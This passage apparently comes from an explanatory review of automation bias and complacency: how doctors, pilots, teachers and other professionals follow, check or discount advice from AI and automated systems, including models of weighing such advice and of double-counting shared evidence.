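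The figure from pathology is much lower, at 7%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of the tumour-cell experiment described earlier. Its 28 experts made 560 estimates alone, then repeated them two weeks later with the AI's help. Experts went from right to wrong after a wrong prediction in 38 of the repeated estimates, and from wrong to right in 29.

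More estimates changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, yet the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Presumably many estimates moved closer to the true percentage without crossing the cutoff between right and wrong.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, not just those where a correct first estimate was followed by a wrong prediction. If, for illustration, a quarter of the predictions were wrong and the experts had started out right in half of those cases, the same 38 mistakes would be 54% of the cases where such a mistake was possible. Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. But such rates depend on how often each system errs, so the similarity is weak evidence that the doctors in these studies were equally susceptible.

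Half of the estimates in each round had a time limit. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's predictions. There were only 38 cases across the timed and untimed conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency. Nobody made both estimates without advice, so some of the 38 cases may be ordinary inconsistency of the kind Hedman's participants showed.

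### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. This suggests that people may follow wrong advice from a colleague just as readily as from an AI system. If so, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for a general habit of deferring to others.

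In a much larger experiment, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with a grade that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers read that a fellow teacher had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. They corrected lenient grades about equally often under both labels, but corrected harsh grades less often when they believed the AI had given them, which widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in June 2026, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* summarises the results.

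Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The experiment randomised the label and the direction of the error, so it can show that the combination mattered, but it did not test this explanation. The 22% is a relative change, so the gap could be a few percentage points or many.

The two experiments may not conflict. The one with physicians compared an AI with a human expert, while the one with teachers compared it with a colleague of equal standing. If people defer to whoever seems to know more, they could defer to an AI about as much as to an expert and more than to a peer, which would fit both results. It wouldn't explain why the teachers treated lenient grades the same whether they came from the AI or a colleague.

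### Whether expertise protects

People with more experience usually make fewer errors when the advice is wrong. They would also have made fewer errors without any advice, so this alone doesn't show that they resist wrong advice better, as is often assumed. The otitis experiment recorded answers before and after the advice, so it can separate the two explanations. The table shows the results for the three images on which the fictitious AI was wrong.

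| Clinical experience | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Right first answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73) | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6 to 10 years (74) | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

The last column is calculated from a ratio that Hedman and colleagues report for each group, the number of right answers given up divided by the number kept. For the most experienced doctors the ratio was 0.9, so they gave up almost as many right answers as they kept. Their accuracy dropped by 20 percentage points, the largest fall of any group. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors, because the ratio is below 1.

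The most experienced doctors led the students by 21 points without the wrong advice and by 19 points with it. Experience made them somewhat less likely to abandon a right answer, but most of their advantage came from knowing more about eardrums.

The same confusion may affect a result from breast imaging. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced trainee radiologists had far lower odds of automation bias than junior ones (odds ratio 0.09). But the study's loose count of automation bias includes mistakes that trainees would have made without the AI, and juniors make more of those. The study also had only 20 trainees, who worked from written descriptions instead of images.

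Something similar could be true of the mammography experiment. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were within three percentage points of each other when the suggestion was right, but 26 points apart when it was wrong. Without unaided readings, we can't tell how much of the 26-point gap reflects resistance to the advice rather than a difference in skill.

Experts might also avoid bad advice by ignoring advice in general. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Relying less on the AI protects them from its errors, but they also benefit less from its correct advice. Leroy and colleagues think they saw this drawback in the autism study. When ADIS was wrong, participants who had completed their medical training made the right decision in four of six cases and trainees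 in none of four. When ADIS was right, the trained clinicians were right in nine of 16 cases and the trainees in 11 of 16.

The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence. It depends on only ten decisions with wrong advice, and the test treated all 42 assisted decisions as independent even though each participant made two of them. The much larger otitis experiment contradicts the idea of a trade-off, because the most experienced doctors in it were also the most willing to accept a correction. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% for the students.

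Professional experience did not stop the pilots from shutting down a healthy engine. They knew which other signs to look for, but that knowledge could help only if they checked them. The pilots could act on the message alone, whereas doctors in the otitis experiment had to look at the eardrum before answering and had already diagnosed it once.

Teachers who reported the most confidence with technology were among the least likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate qualifications. Monash Business School presents this as a warning about the people leading the adoption of AI in schools. But teachers can feel confident with technology without knowing how a grading system fails, and those who understood such failures might still have done better.

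## Complacency: why people stop checking

Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It overlaps with automation bias, but either can occur alone. A pilot who stops glancing at the altimeter because the autopilot has always held its altitude is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. A pilot who checks the altimeter, sees the wrong altitude and still trusts the autopilot shows automation bias without complacency. Both occur when someone accepts advice without checking easily available evidence against it.

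NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents once defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) quote this definition in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* but call the term poorly defined. Self-satisfaction sounds like a character flaw. Later researchers instead studied what people pay attention to, which is easier to measure.

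### How attention moves away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has several tasks at once, and a machine handles one of them.
2. She gives more of her attention to the tasks that only she is doing, and less to the automated one.
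3. Usually the machine works. Sometimes it fails and she doesn't notice. Either way, she sees no harm from having looked less.
4. Her confidence grows, and she looks even less.

People who notice a failure may become less complacent, but those who rarely check will miss many failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

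Complacency may not require a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, based on neural networks, that reproduced the main experimental findings, including the decline in monitoring. This suggests that ordinary learning could produce complacency, although a simulation can match people's behaviour without working the way people do.

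### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. It reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a desktop flight simulator. A 1992 report details what appears to be the first experiment, in which 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges.

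Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the routine fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

For one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period (87.5%) for half of these people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. If the subgroups were equal in size, both groups had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per ten minutes themselves.

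The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, people with the varying routine caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. The researchers then switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. People in the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

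The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people form a fixed idea of a machine when they first use it and that unchanging performance reinforces the idea, even when the performance is poor. In line with this, people whose routine missed seven malfunctions per block did not catch a significantly larger share of the missed malfunctions than people whose routine missed two. But with about six people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

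Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The missed malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with other tasks.

Competing tasks may matter less for automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in single tasks such as reading scans and electrocardiograms. This is possibly because a scan, unlike a gauge, can't be checked at a glance. It contains more detail than most readers will examine closely, so they have to divide their attention even within one task.

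### Looking without taking in the evidence

Skitka thought that people in her flight simulator obeyed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges, but she had no record of where they looked. Researchers in Berlin solved this problem with a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and participants could check the diagnosis against readings that stayed hidden until clicked. Each click showed a reading for ten seconds, so the researchers knew what each person had looked at.

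*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two earlier studies of this kind, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed, so incomplete checking explains most of these errors, as Skitka had supposed.

Manzey and colleagues then looked more closely at the remaining errors. Some people seemed to have understood the contradicting readings but decided to believe the aid. Others seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A record of clicks can't distinguish these two groups because it shows only what people opened.

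If people look without taking in what they see, requiring staff to open the original record before accepting advice will prevent fewer errors than the rule's designers expect. A doctor might open a scan without taking it in and honestly remember having checked it, and the hospital's log would show that she opened it.

### The first failure after perfect performance

Complacency should be worst when a system has never failed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, using another simulated process-control task. Participants with an automated aid first completed several trials in which its advice was always right. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group never had an aid.

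While the aid worked, its users diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort than people without it. When it failed, they did worse on all three measures. Losing the advice made people slower and modestly less accurate, whereas wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the first effect to complacency and the second to automation bias. These causes overlap, because someone who accepts wrong advice without checking it is also complacent. The practical difference is that people can see when advice is missing and start working on the problem themselves, but wrong advice looks like the correct advice that came before it.

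The same pattern appeared in a simulation of a robotic arm that Wickens (2021) describes in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. Some participants steered the arm themselves along a guidance line, while others supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After training, the automation worked perfectly for six trials. On the seventh, the system received wrong coordinates and its guidance led the arm into a table. The collision alarm also failed. The autopilot gave better results than manual steering on the normal trials but worse results when the guidance was wrong.

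Wickens argues that systems which do more of the work help more when they are right and do more damage when they fail. A meta-analysis he cites broadly supports this. However, Manzey and colleagues found complacency with all three of the aids they compared, and no clear increase in it as the aids took over more of the work. People who had used the most automated aid had more trouble working by hand afterwards. So a more automated system may do more damage when it fails even if its users check it just as often.

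Experience does not remove the problem. In another study that Wickens describes, 48 people with air-traffic experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in conflict with another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than they had with correct advice. The drop was much smaller for the half who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which made the new conflict easier to see.

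### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like these do not prove complacency. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention among them, and a reliable machine needs less of it than an unreliable one. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss some failures. To show that she is complacent, researchers need to establish how often she should have checked the machine and show that she checked it less often.

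In the 1993 experiment, for example, a malfunction lasted ten seconds if the participant missed it, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of the malfunctions. Whether that is too seldom depends on how much attention the target and fuel tasks needed between glances. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on those two tasks, but also to watch for failures of the routine.

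Still, the results of that experiment don't fit the objection well. The 1992 report mentions no significant difference between the groups in how well they handled the target or the fuel. If people with the varying routine caught more failures without doing worse on those tasks, people with the constant routine could probably have looked more often without doing much worse on them either. This is evidence of real complacency, though a group of 24 is too small to rule out a modest drop in performance on those tasks.

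Moray and Inagaki's point can be put as a rule for single decisions. A check is worth making when

cost of the check < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss from the error

Suppose that 2% of a system's advice is wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error wastes 500 minutes. A check then saves up to 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes on average. If only 0.5% of the advice is wrong, it saves up to 2 minutes. Skipping a check that takes 5 minutes is therefore a mistake with the first system but sensible with the second, even though the user will sometimes follow wrong advice as a result.

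The rule leaves out the harm that checks can do. If checking leads her to reject 1% of the correct advice, and each such mistake also loses 500, the expected loss with the first system is 0.98 × 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. This offsets more than half of the 8.

Wickens uses a model of where people look that has similar terms. People look more often at a display that stands out, that they expect to change or that matters to their task, and less often at one that takes effort to reach. Expected change resembles the rule's error rate, importance resembles its loss, and effort resembles its cost. But the rule has no term for how much a display stands out, though a flashing light can draw attention from a less noticeable gauge that matters more.

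The rule justifies checking less only when the person knows the numbers, and she often doesn't. A system that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing a hundred correct results in a row, a run that may feel like proof that it is nearly perfect. To rule out an error rate of 0.5% with the same confidence, she would need about 600 correct results in a row. She would also have to check each one, because unnoticed errors look like successes. If she stops checking because the system seems reliable, she can't find out how often it is wrong.

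The person who does the check may also not be the one who bears the loss from an error. Suppose an error causes a loss of 500, of which the doctor bears 50 and the patient bears the rest. With a 2% error rate, a check is worth 0.8 to the doctor and 8 to the two combined. If the check takes time and effort that the doctor values at 5, skipping it is rational for her in a narrow sense but leaves the two of them worse off overall. Telling her to trust the system less would not change her incentives.

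Errors also tend to cluster. If one case in ten is unusual, a system with an average error rate of 2% might be wrong on 15.5% of unusual cases and 0.5% of ordinary ones. A check that costs 10 is then worth 8 on average, but 62 on unusual cases and 2 on ordinary ones. The best policy is to check every unusual case and no others, provided the user can recognise them. When errors cluster in time, for instance after a faulty software update, catching one can reveal many more, so a single check is worth more than this calculation implies.

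### Whether automation bias is a moral failure

The rule covers when checking is worthwhile, but not whether failing to check is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias can be a moral failure, and they distinguish two kinds. A person shows weak automation bias when she follows advice without trying to verify it, and strong automation bias when she considers contradicting evidence but follows the advice anyway. Both require that someone with her training could have recognised the contradiction without unreasonable effort. An operator whose workload leaves no time to check is therefore not biased in their sense.

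They consider weak automation bias in high-stakes work a form of negligence, because the person should have known better and taken more care. Strong automation bias is deference, where the person treats the system's judgement as more credible than her own simply because it comes from the system. They argue that this interferes with her autonomy and with her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

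In 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three aircrew. Its operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

Whether skipping a check is negligent depends on how much care the situation demands, and one way to judge that is to weigh the effort of the check against its expected benefit. A doctor who skips a check that takes more effort than it is worth has not obviously neglected anyone, even if the advice turns out to be wrong and the evidence was within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for checks that demand too much effort, but they say less about checks that would achieve too little.

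The case for strong automation bias has more gaps. Its main medical example is a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which experts repeated their estimates with an AI's help. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 changes from right to wrong as strong automation bias and the 29 from wrong to right as successes. But an expert could have had the same reasons for changing her estimate in both sets. If the two sets differ only in outcome, calling one biased is a judgement made in hindsight.

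Following a better adviser will sometimes produce errors too. If the imaginary decision-maker with 200 questions could not tell who was right, her best policy was to follow the advice every time, even though that meant giving up 30 right answers.

A reviewer raised a version of this objection with Jovchevski and colleagues, suggesting that someone unsure of her own judgement may be rational to defer. They reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, whatever the person thinks of her own ability. This is true of trust, but to decide when to follow advice, she also has to compare the system's ability with her own, so justified doubt about her own answer is relevant.

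Their second reply is more persuasive. They describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, yet he follows it because it has usually been right before. He has ignored a specific reason to doubt the system, which would be a mistake even if the applicant later defaulted, so whether his decision is biased doesn't depend on the outcome. A definition of strong automation bias based on this example would cover people who ignore good reasons to doubt the advice, but not those who merely had bad luck.

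Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's earlier choices. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The experiment shows that people do act on AI advice that contradicts their own assessment, as Jovchevski and colleagues claim. Whether the 44% were wrong to do so depends on how much reason they had to trust the advice.

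The argument from autonomy is also open to doubt. One version is that a person who defers may be acting on inconsistent beliefs, because she thinks both that the advice is wrong and that she should follow it. But her beliefs are consistent if the advice has changed her mind, and she is acting on her own reasons if she follows it because she thinks the system is usually better than she is. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that this version covers only some cases. They prefer the argument that excessive trust can leave people unable to see themselves as legitimate decision-makers. This claim is partly psychological, and it needs evidence about how people come to see their role after long use of such systems.

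Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at something they can't verify. They also separate automation bias from deference under institutional pressure. In a survey they cite, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that many of them did not consider very reliable, because using them reduced their own professional risk. These people don't have automation bias, since they don't overtrust the tools, but they may be less free to decide for themselves than someone who has it.

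### Losing the skill needed to check

The cost rule treats the chance of catching an error as fixed, but that chance can fall if people stop practising. If someone who once caught 80% of errors now catches 40%, a check that was worth 8 is worth only 4, so she has even less reason to make it. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony that the human operator's contribution may become more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced. The operator has to step in when conditions are abnormal, but she may have had little recent practice.

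A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experienced doctors can become worse at spotting growths on their own after working with AI. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before and some after the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the video. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational and covered a few months, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop.

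In a four-week study that MIT researchers published in April 2026, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake. They worked on some items alone and on others with an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could search Google. According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, the assistant raised their chance of a correct answer by 21%, but by the fourth week their results without it were 15.3% worse than at the start.

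If people who never had the assistant would also have declined, through boredom or because the later items were harder, the drop is not evidence of lost skill. Four weeks is also too short to show whether the skill would return with practice, and most participants lived in the United States or Britain. Both studies measured how well people worked without AI, which is a related but different skill from spotting its errors.

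About a quarter of the MIT participants believed they were getting better at recognising fakes when their results showed the opposite. People who misjudge their skill this way will also overestimate how many of a system's errors they would catch.

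## How people combine advice with their own judgement

A decision-maker who has checked the evidence and formed her own view still has to decide how far the advice should change it. On a yes-or-no question, she can only keep her answer or change it. But many judgements are numbers, such as a share of tumour cells or a probability of disease, and researchers can then measure how much she adjusts her estimate after seeing the advice.

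### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. Her software's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the software's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the software and 1 if she adopted its figure.

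The measure breaks down when the advice is close to the first answer. If the software had said 41% and she had still settled on 45%, her weight would be 5. If it had said 40%, the same as her first answer, the weight would be undefined, so this measure misses false reassurance too. Averages also hide differences between people. A group with an average weight of 0.5 may contain people who all move halfway towards the advice, or equal numbers who copy it and who ignore it.

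There is also no single correct weight. If the pathologist and the software make independent errors of the same typical size, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, a weight of 0.5 gives the most accurate estimates on average. If the software's typical error is instead half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8. An average weight of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that people listen too little, unless the study also shows how accurate the advice was compared with their own answers.

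### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just considered, even if that number is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

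Advice usually carries information, so moving towards it may be sensible, and a weight of advice above zero doesn't prove anchoring. Anchoring does suggest that it matters whether people see the advice before or after making their own estimate. A pathologist who sees the software's estimate of 60% first may adjust too little from it, while one who has already written down 40% may stay too close to her own figure. Asking people for their own estimate first may therefore lower the weight of advice.

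Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, recruited people online to answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. One group answered each question alone before using the chatbot, and the other could use it immediately. On their own, the two models differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points. The accuracy of the people using them differed by only 9 points when they could use the chatbot immediately, and by 5 when they answered alone first.

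People who stick to their first answers would produce this pattern, because the difference between the two models would affect their final answers less. But people who have already worked on a question may also be better at spotting a weak model's mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also weigh advice differently depending on whom it is about. Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for it in experiments where participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted.

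In their first experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the human expert's. Because the test only compared the two, people could still have followed both too often.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance from a teacher who belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference, so the stereotype seems to have mattered more than the source of the advice.

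The participants in those two experiments were ordinary citizens. The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after the Netherlands' recent childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. That may be right, but both the timing and the participants' profession had changed, so the experiment can't show which mattered. With one positive result and one null result, selective adherence is a plausible risk that still needs more evidence.

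*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive-policing system, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. The study concludes that officers do not trust AI blindly, which could help them correct the AI's errors, but that a fair system may do little to correct their own biases. However, officers who follow advice they already agreed with have not necessarily relied on it.

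Even when an algorithm agrees with an officer, its advice can do harm by making her overconfident. The algorithm may have learned from past decisions by officers who shared her assumptions, in which case its agreement gives her little new information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia, then looks at an X-ray and estimates the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI system also puts the chance at 80%. If the system used entirely separate evidence, the two sets of odds multiply to 16 to 1, and she should now be about 94% sure. If it read the same X-ray in the same way, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. Correlation neglect is treating advice as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence one already has, as she would if she moved to 94% in the second case.

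*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem for yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely at the start. The person and the AI each hold several pieces of evidence, and they may hold some of the same evidence.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓₕ, ℓₐ | The person's evidence and the AI's evidence on one question, as log-odds. Positive values favour "yes", negative values favour "no", and values further from zero are stronger. |
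| τₕ, τₐ | The capability of the person and of the AI, meaning how informative their evidence usually is. |
| λ | Overlap: the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, from 0 to 1. |
| α | Awareness: how much of that overlap the person takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). |
| β | Trust: the factor by which she scales the AI's evidence. Full trust is 1, and lower values mean she discounts it. |
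| wₕ, wₐ | The weights she ends up giving to her own evidence and to the AI's. |

Kong and colleagues call β trust, although it describes what a person does with the advice and so is closer to reliance.

Working alone, either party is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When they work together, the person answers "yes" if wₕℓₕ + wₐℓₐ is above zero. Her weights are:

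wₕ = (τₕ − αλτₐ) / (τₕ − α²λ²τₐ)

wₐ = β × τₕ(1 − αλ) / (τₕ − α²λ²τₐ)

Her accuracy is then Φ(r), where

r = (wₕτₕ + wₐτₐ) / √(2(wₕ²τₕ + wₐ²τₐ + 2wₕwₐλτₐ))

The top of the fraction measures how strongly the combined evidence points to the right answer, and the bottom measures how much that evidence varies by chance. The last term at the bottom accounts for evidence that the person and the adviser share. The more they share, the more their errors coincide, and the less one can correct the other.

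If the person ignores the overlap (α = 0), her weights are 1 and β, however much evidence the two share. The ideal decision-maker has α = 1 and β = 1. In this model, she is always at least as accurate as the person or the AI alone, because she gives the advice the correct weight for the new information it adds.

### A case where advice does harm

In a hypothetical case, a person has a capability of 1, an AI has a capability of 0.4, and the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence.

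| How she decides | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI's evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 0 | 76.0% |
| Copying the AI | 0 | 1 | 67.3% |
| Ignoring the overlap, full trust | 1 | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ignoring the overlap, trust of 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 76.1% |
| Ideal weighting | 0.95 | 0.15 | 76.1% |

For the third row, r is 1.4/√4.24, or about 0.68, and Φ(0.68) is about 75.2%. The AI's evidence is informative, but she does slightly worse with the advice than without it.

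Two mistakes can cancel out, as in the fourth row, where a person who ignores the overlap but also discounts the advice heavily does almost as well as the ideal decision-maker. In this example, she is more accurate than she would be alone as long as her trust stays below one third. Training her to trust the AI fully, without teaching her about the overlap, would make her less accurate.

More generally, advice helps someone who ignores overlap only if

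τₐ > τₕ(β + 2λ − 2)/β

With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, the advice helps only if the AI's capability is above 0.8 (about 73.6% accuracy alone). Above a capability of about 1.07 (76.8% accuracy), the AI does better alone than the person and AI do together. Complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone, is possible only in the narrow range between these two capabilities. With an overlap of 0.1, the advice would always help, and the pair would do better than the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reached about 96%.

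Improving the AI can also make the person less accurate at first. With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, raising the AI's capability from 0.1 to 0.29 lowers the person's accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%, because she has more shared evidence to count twice. Above 0.29, the new information begins to outweigh the double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the model, makes the general point that advice does harm when the penalty for using it badly exceeds the value of what it adds.

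All of these effects are small. Even with full trust and complete overlap, double counting puts this person at most about 1.3 points below her unaided accuracy. Losses are much larger in the experiments with seeded errors because they are measured only on cases where the advice was wrong, whereas the model averages over all cases.

### What the model finds in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to the ChatBench data, which cover 643 workers. They kept only workers who had answered before consulting the chatbot and conversations in which the chatbot had committed to one of the options, which left 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers. Nobody planted errors in the advice. GPT-4o's recommendations were right 88.4% of the time and Llama's 78.7%.

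The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI, a gain of 21 points. This gain is probably overstated, because the calculation excludes 685 conversations with no clear recommendation. Chang and colleagues found that people who answered first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the AI's help but changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who began at 61.2% would gain about 15 points.

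With GPT-4o's advice, the workers reached 85.1% accuracy, significantly below that of the model's own recommendations. They were right in 51 cases where GPT-4o was wrong, but wrong in 89 cases where it was right. With Llama's advice, they reached 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's own 78.7%.

Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285, which means that workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. Workers still followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements. The estimate doesn't measure how far they moved towards the advice or how much of it they rejected.

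The estimate also rests on the doubtful assumption that workers could tell from the conversation how likely the AI was to be right on each question. Kong and colleagues took that likelihood from tests in which each model answered the same question up to 50 times. In 62% of the observations, the model had been right every time or wrong every time, and the researchers treated these as probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%. The workers had seen only one conversation and none of the test results, so they could hardly have given the advice the weight that a 99.5% probability deserves.

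The workers' prompts also affected the advice they got. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user finished with a wrong answer although GPT-4o had been right in all 50 test runs. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Many users had asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number that the problem needed. So a worker who copied every recommendation might still appear to give the AI too little weight, because the advice she received was less accurate than the AI's answers in the test runs.

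Awareness of overlap is only weakly identified, meaning that very different values fit the data about equally well. Kong and colleagues estimate it at 0.315 with one method and 1 with the other. They reject the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, but can't narrow the range much further. Their preferred estimates of the overlap itself are only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. With so little shared evidence, people who account for overlap behave almost the same as people who ignore it. ChatBench is therefore poorly suited to detecting the harm in the worked example, which assumed an overlap of 0.9.

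To estimate what better calibrated trust might achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7%. Accuracy would have been slightly higher if workers had always used GPT-4o's answer.

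With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The real workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the rule could not do. Telling people to trust AI more would therefore have helped the other group but probably hurt the Llama group. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current systems, so the point at which people stop adding anything to the AI's advice may be quite different now.

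### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray

Overlap should matter more in radiology, where the doctor and the software examine the same image. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The advice came from an image classifier published in 2019, which gave a probability for each possible condition. Any errors in the advice were the classifier's real mistakes, not ones planted for the experiment.

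The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In part of the experiment, the same radiologist assessed the same patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to limit the effects of memory and anchoring. In another part, radiologists saw the AI's predictions only after making an unaided assessment. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses.

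The AI classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The advice improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made them worse when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve the diagnoses, so the radiologists could use new information.

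Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings. Only the second error can explain the harm, because an uncertain prediction based on the same image adds little information to make up for the double counting. Someone who gives good advice too little weight, but otherwise combines it correctly, gains less than she could but still does better than she would alone.

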